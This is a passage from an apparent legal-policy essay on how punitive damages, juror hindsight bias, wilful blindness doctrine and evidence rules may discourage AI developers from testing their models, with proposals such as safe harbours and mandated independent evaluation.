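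California's rule on punitive damages would create a further problem, because it requires awareness of probable harm. Given enough cars and collisions, Ford's managers could expect some Pinto owners to be burned. An AI developer might honestly estimate a 2 per cent chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. Under the Colorado court's approach in the skiing case, that could be a substantial risk if thousands of people might die. But a California judge who read the word "probability" in *Grimshaw* literally could rule out punitive damages, even if the company had recorded that estimate.

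## How jurors judge a company that measured its risk, and what that does to testing

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire burned people in a Chevrolet Malibu. A company memo had put the benefit of preventing deaths in such fires at about $2.40 a car, and the plaintiffs said putting the fuel tank in a safer position would have cost $8.59. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters. The trial judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

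If jurors punish a company for calculating a risk, an AI developer has a reason not to calculate it. Researchers have tested how jurors react by having mock jurors read or watch an invented case and give a verdict.

### Punishing the calculation

In the best-known experiment, described in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave 489 jury-eligible people different versions of a story about a carmaker. The company could have changed its cars' electrical design for $40 million, or $400 a car, and expected the change to prevent ten deaths. It kept the old design and people died. Courts awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company fixed its later models. The participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award them and how much. Another 206 people took part in a follow-up. The results below come from Viscusi's *Pricing Lives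 for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

| What the company did | Share who would award punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis, and did not think the risk was significant | 85 per cent | $1 million |
| Weighed cost against risk, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Weighed cost against risk, valuing a life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
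| Ignored an analysis by one of its engineers (follow-up) | 89 per cent | $3 million |
| Weighed cost against risk, and explained how such analyses had made its cars safer (follow-up) | 76 per cent | $1 million |

The company that used the regulator's figure of $3 million per life valued ten lives at $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the change. It received the largest award even though it had followed the government's method. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more.

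The analysis affected the size of the awards much more than how often jurors made them. The abstract of Viscusi's working paper says analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but his 2015 account reports no such increase for the companies in the second and third rows.

The participants may not have been punishing companies for analysing the risk. The company that made no analysis thought there might be some risk but didn't believe it was significant, which is a defence under a subjective test of recklessness. The companies that did an analysis expected ten deaths and went ahead, so they could only argue that the risk was justified. The larger awards against them may partly reflect jurors applying the law. It is harder to explain why 85 per cent wanted to punish the company that had thought the risk was small.

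The psychologist Robert MacCoun raised a related objection in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. Viscusi attributed his results to hindsight, but all his participants knew about the deaths, and only the reasons for the company's decision varied. MacCoun suggests that the results may instead show a disagreement about values between risk analysts and ordinary people.

The real General Motors memo isn't a clear example of jurors punishing good analysis either, because it valued a life at about $200,000. Viscusi recalculated the benefit of moving the tank using $7 million, a figure that economists' estimates supported at the time of the trial, and got $77 a car, well above the cost of $8.59.

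The last row of the table shows the most encouraging result for an AI developer. Those participants read that earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, and that the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. Three-quarters of them still wanted to punish the carmaker. An AI developer could make a similar argument if it could show a jury several releases it had delayed because of bad test results.

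### Judging a risk after the harm

Once people know that something happened, they tend to think it was likely all along. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have found it in more than a hundred studies. In a recklessness case, hindsight bias could make jurors think that a small risk was substantial and that the defendant must have noticed it.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. It concerned a city that had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when ice or a loose boat might get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage. On a common test of negligence, a precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

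$100,000 < P × $1,000,000

The city therefore needed an operator if the yearly chance of a flood, P, was above 10 per cent. One group of students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood. The others heard it as a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery, and were told to consider only what the city could have known beforehand.

Only 6 of the 25 students at the hearing (24 per cent) would have hired the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge had told about half of the trial group that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to imagine other ways events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference, as 56 per cent of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not.

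A witness had taken the students through sixty years of river levels, so good data from before the accident did not prevent the bias. Likewise, if an AI developer had honestly put a risk at 2 per cent, its written estimate might not persuade jurors who knew about the disaster. But the experiment was about negligence, so the students judged what the city should have done, not whether an official had consciously disregarded the danger.

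*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) tested how hindsight affects judgments about punitive damages. People eligible for jury service watched a video about a railway. Some judged whether the railway should obey an order to stop running trains on track declared hazardous. Others learned that an accident had followed and judged whether the railway was liable for punitive damages. The two groups differed greatly on almost every measure. Participants who took the role of a juror showed slightly less hindsight bias about liability than those who gave a personal opinion. Whether the accident did $240,000 or $24 million of damage had no effect.

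Judges may not do much better than jurors. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) reports that, in a similar railway case, judges' views before and after the accident were more consistent than jurors'. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes the research behind that comparison. According to MacCoun, Lempert found roughly equal bias in the two groups after allowing for differences in how the researchers had questioned them. An experiment with 84 German judges, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, also found hindsight bias. Trying an AI case without a jury would therefore not remove the problem.

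### Telling knowledge from recklessness

Jurors also have to apply the legal categories of mental state. Francis Shen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can do this in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011). Their participants read short scenarios in which a man caused harm in one of the Model Penal Code's four states of mind or without fault. People could usually recognise purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but could not reliably tell knowing from reckless conduct. In a follow-up, *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Matthew Ginther and colleagues found that this difficulty depended partly on the wording.

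This confusion could hurt a developer whose files include a forecast of how many injuries will occur. Courts usually treat such a forecast as evidence of recklessness at most, but jurors might take it as proof that the company knew it would hurt someone. The confusion matters less in a claim for punitive damages based on conscious disregard, because either recklessness or knowledge is enough.

The scenarios also made the task easier than a trial would, because they described what the man was thinking and participants only had to classify it. Jurors in an AI case would have to infer an executive's thinking from test reports, messages and her own testimony.

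### What a short case leaves out

A real trial over an AI disaster might last weeks. Both sides would call experts, and the executive could explain her decision and face cross-examination. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) criticises much of the punitive damages research for using very brief simulated trials that left out the defence's arguments and gave participants information that favoured the plaintiff. A one-page story is likely to omit an AI developer's best arguments, about its safeguards and the limits of its tests.

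Vidmar also notes that Exxon paid for much of this research, including work by Viscusi and his co-authors. Exxon cited the research in its appeal against a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The results may still be right, but the funding is a reason to want replications by people with no connection to a defendant. Many researchers have replicated hindsight bias, but the finding about corporate risk analysis comes largely from two experiments by Viscusi.

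Most mock jurors also decide alone. MacCoun cites evidence that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. But Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews research finding that deliberation can make awards larger and more variable. Clearer instructions may not help much, since mock jurors in another experiment could not or would not follow a set of model instructions on punitive damages (Viscusi 2002).

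Real punitive awards are also much rarer than the 85 per cent in Viscusi's experiment might suggest. Vidmar and a colleague counted about 23 a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998, only about 7 per cent of them in product cases. The two figures measure different things, because many real cases settle or fail before a jury can consider punishment. The experiments are good evidence that these biases exist, but they can't show how often the biases decide a trial.

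Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which mock jurors judged an AI developer on its own evaluations. A useful experiment would keep the accident the same and vary whether the company had skipped a test, run it and ignored the result, or run it and added a safeguard that failed. Viscusi's scenarios did not include a company that had tried to fix the fault at issue.

### Why a developer might test less

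In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that the threat of lawsuits could make AI more dangerous by giving developers a reason not to test their models, or not to investigate further or tell anyone if they find something worrying. A developer that looks for risks can use its diligence as a defence, but he argues that its records also give plaintiffs evidence that the model can cause the harm and that the company knew it could, which opens the way to punitive damages.

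Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to test, but regulators often push them to test anyway. Ramakrishnan worries more about AI because it has much less regulation of that kind and because most of the expertise is inside the companies. If those companies stop looking for a danger, there may be nobody else who can find it.

He doesn't think strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, would solve the problem. Evidence that the company knew of the risk would still increase punitive damages. The company would also have more reason to avoid evidence that its model caused an injury, because the victim would have to prove little besides causation.

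An invented example shows when a company saves money by not testing. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a serious fault. A test costs $1 million and will certainly find the fault, and a repair costs $10 million. An unrepaired fault will certainly hurt people. If they sue, the company pays $50 million if it didn't know about the fault and $200 million if it did.

| What the company does | Average cost if victims always sue | Average cost if only one harm in ten leads to a suit |
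|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Tests, and repairs any fault | $2 million | $2 million |
| Tests, and leaves the fault | $21 million | $3 million |

Testing and repairing is the cheapest choice for a company when victims always sue, but not testing becomes cheapest when most of them don't, perhaps because they can't tell what hurt them. This is a realistic problem for AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a woman who loses her bank login to a criminal and never learns that he used AI. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer can make harm harder to trace by releasing a model for anyone to download, because the developer then has no record of how people use it.

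Fear of lawsuits mostly discourages tests for harms that victims would struggle to trace and tests for faults the company doesn't expect to repair. Catastrophic risks may fall into the second group, because there may be no known way to make the model safe, and the only adequate response may be not to release it. Very large harms further weaken the incentive to test, since a company can't pay more than it has.

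The best evidence that companies react this way comes from General Motors. In 2014 it recalled cars with faulty ignition switches that had caused at least 13 deaths. Viscusi found no sign in the company's 315-page investigative report that anyone had weighed the costs and risks of the switch. Officials were told to avoid words such as "defect". Staff described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to act, knowing that nobody would. Viscusi thinks this culture probably developed in response to how juries had treated earlier risk analyses. That is plausible, but he infers it from the order of events, and ordinary reluctance to pay for a recall would also explain much of it.

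AI developers still appear to be publishing system cards. OpenAI released its detailed system card for Astra three months after Florida quoted an older report against the company. But a published card can't show which tests a company decided not to run, or which findings staff discussed only by phone.

### Wilful blindness

The haulage owner might try to protect himself by taping over his brake warning light. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, the law treats a person who deliberately avoids the truth as though he knew it.

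The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers, that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A Hong Kong company had copied a fryer made by SEB, a French firm, and then asked an American lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The company met both requirements.

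A developer that has never thought of a danger would not meet the first requirement. One that suspects a danger but merely fails to test for it may not meet the second, because the Court rejected a looser standard that didn't require active efforts to avoid knowing. Cancelling a test is therefore much better evidence than never proposing one. An email saying "don't run the stolen-account test, we know what it'll show" would come close to proving both requirements.

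A plaintiff who only has to prove recklessness will often not need the doctrine of wilful blindness, which is a substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech* the Court contrasted wilful blindness with recklessness, which requires less. If the haulage owner covered the light because he suspected that the brakes were failing, he was already aware of the risk when he sent the truck out. In a footnote in *Farmer*, the Court similarly said that a prison official can't escape liability by refusing to verify facts he strongly suspected were true.

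A developer that avoids testing may still be liable, which is the strongest reply to the worry that developers will choose ignorance. If it suspects its model can attack hospitals and releases it untested, it may be reckless, and even without that suspicion it may be negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it, and think the company could plausibly be liable when somebody uses the model to build a computer worm. They add that courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. Not testing for a danger therefore becomes harder to justify as more developers test for it.

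The largest developers would also struggle to claim that they suspected nothing, because their own safety frameworks and older system cards would be evidence against them. If a company tested five models for hacking ability but not the sixth, a jury would want to know why. A new company with no published framework could claim ignorance more convincingly, although its staff may have worked at an older one.

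Viscusi's experiment also suggests that ignorance is poor protection, since 85 per cent of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. But the median award against that company was a tenth of the award against the company that had used the regulator's figure, so a lawyer who cared only about the size of the payment might still advise against writing the numbers down.

### Repairs are protected, but tests usually aren't

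Fear of lawsuits could also discourage repairs, so courts limit the use of repairs made after an accident as evidence. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops a plaintiff from using them to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning.

The rule has several gaps that matter to an AI developer:

- It doesn't cover repairs made before the injury in the case, such as OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face attack if an agent hurts someone next year.
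- The plaintiff can use a later repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. A developer that says nobody could have added an identity check may have to explain why it added one a week after the attack.
- Federal courts have often held that a test or investigation after an accident is not itself a protective measure. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court refused to extend the rule to a stress test run after a helicopter crash.
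- State rules can be narrower. California's highest court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version did not apply to strict product liability claims.

The lack of protection for tests is the most serious gap for AI. A developer that adds a safeguard after an attack can usually prevent the safeguard from being used to prove fault, but not the investigation its engineers relied on to decide what to add. That investigation may show which warnings staff had received and missed.

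### Requiring tests, or protecting them

A law that requires testing leaves developers less choice about whether to test. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act requires written safety protocols. Ramakrishnan notes that both laws cover some harm that a model does without meaningful human oversight.

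These duties are limited. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or do more than $1 billion of damage, so a test for danger to suicidal users would usually fall outside it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. Developers can also largely choose their own tests, so a developer that feared a bad result could pick an easier test, as Johnson & Johnson did with asbestos.

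Viscusi's 2015 article instead proposes a safe harbour for companies that weigh costs and benefits by the federal government's method and use its value for a life, then $9.1 million. If the analysis showed that a safety feature wasn't worth its cost, the company could present it to the jury, but the plaintiff could not bring it up first. If the analysis showed that the feature was worth its cost and the company left it out anyway, the company would have no protection.

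That last condition is sensible because victims could still use the most damaging evidence of recklessness. In the hospital example, a week's delay to add an identity check would almost certainly have been worthwhile, so the tester's report would get no protection. The proposal is harder to apply to catastrophic risks. A carmaker can estimate deaths from years of crash records, but an AI developer might have to guess the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and it could choose a number low enough to qualify for protection.

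Congress has already protected some candid reporting in medicine. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports of mistakes to approved safety organisations, and courts generally can't force hospitals to give those reports to a plaintiff. The patient's original medical records stay available. A similar law for AI might protect a developer's frank analysis of a near miss while leaving the raw test results open to discovery. Staff could then discuss more freely what went wrong, but a plaintiff would lose the messages that best show what the staff had understood.

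To make ignorance more expensive, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that injures someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or failing to hire credible independent evaluators. Directors and officers could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had never hired such evaluators. In the invented example, when only one harm in ten leads to a suit, not testing remains cheaper than testing and repairing until the developer has to pay $200 million per suit for an untested fault, as much as for a known one.

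Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully correct the incentive, and would rather the law required developers to investigate their risks and gave independent experts or officials the power to check. That would also help with proof, because a developer would find it much harder to avoid learning about a danger if an outside inspector could run the test and send the result to its board.
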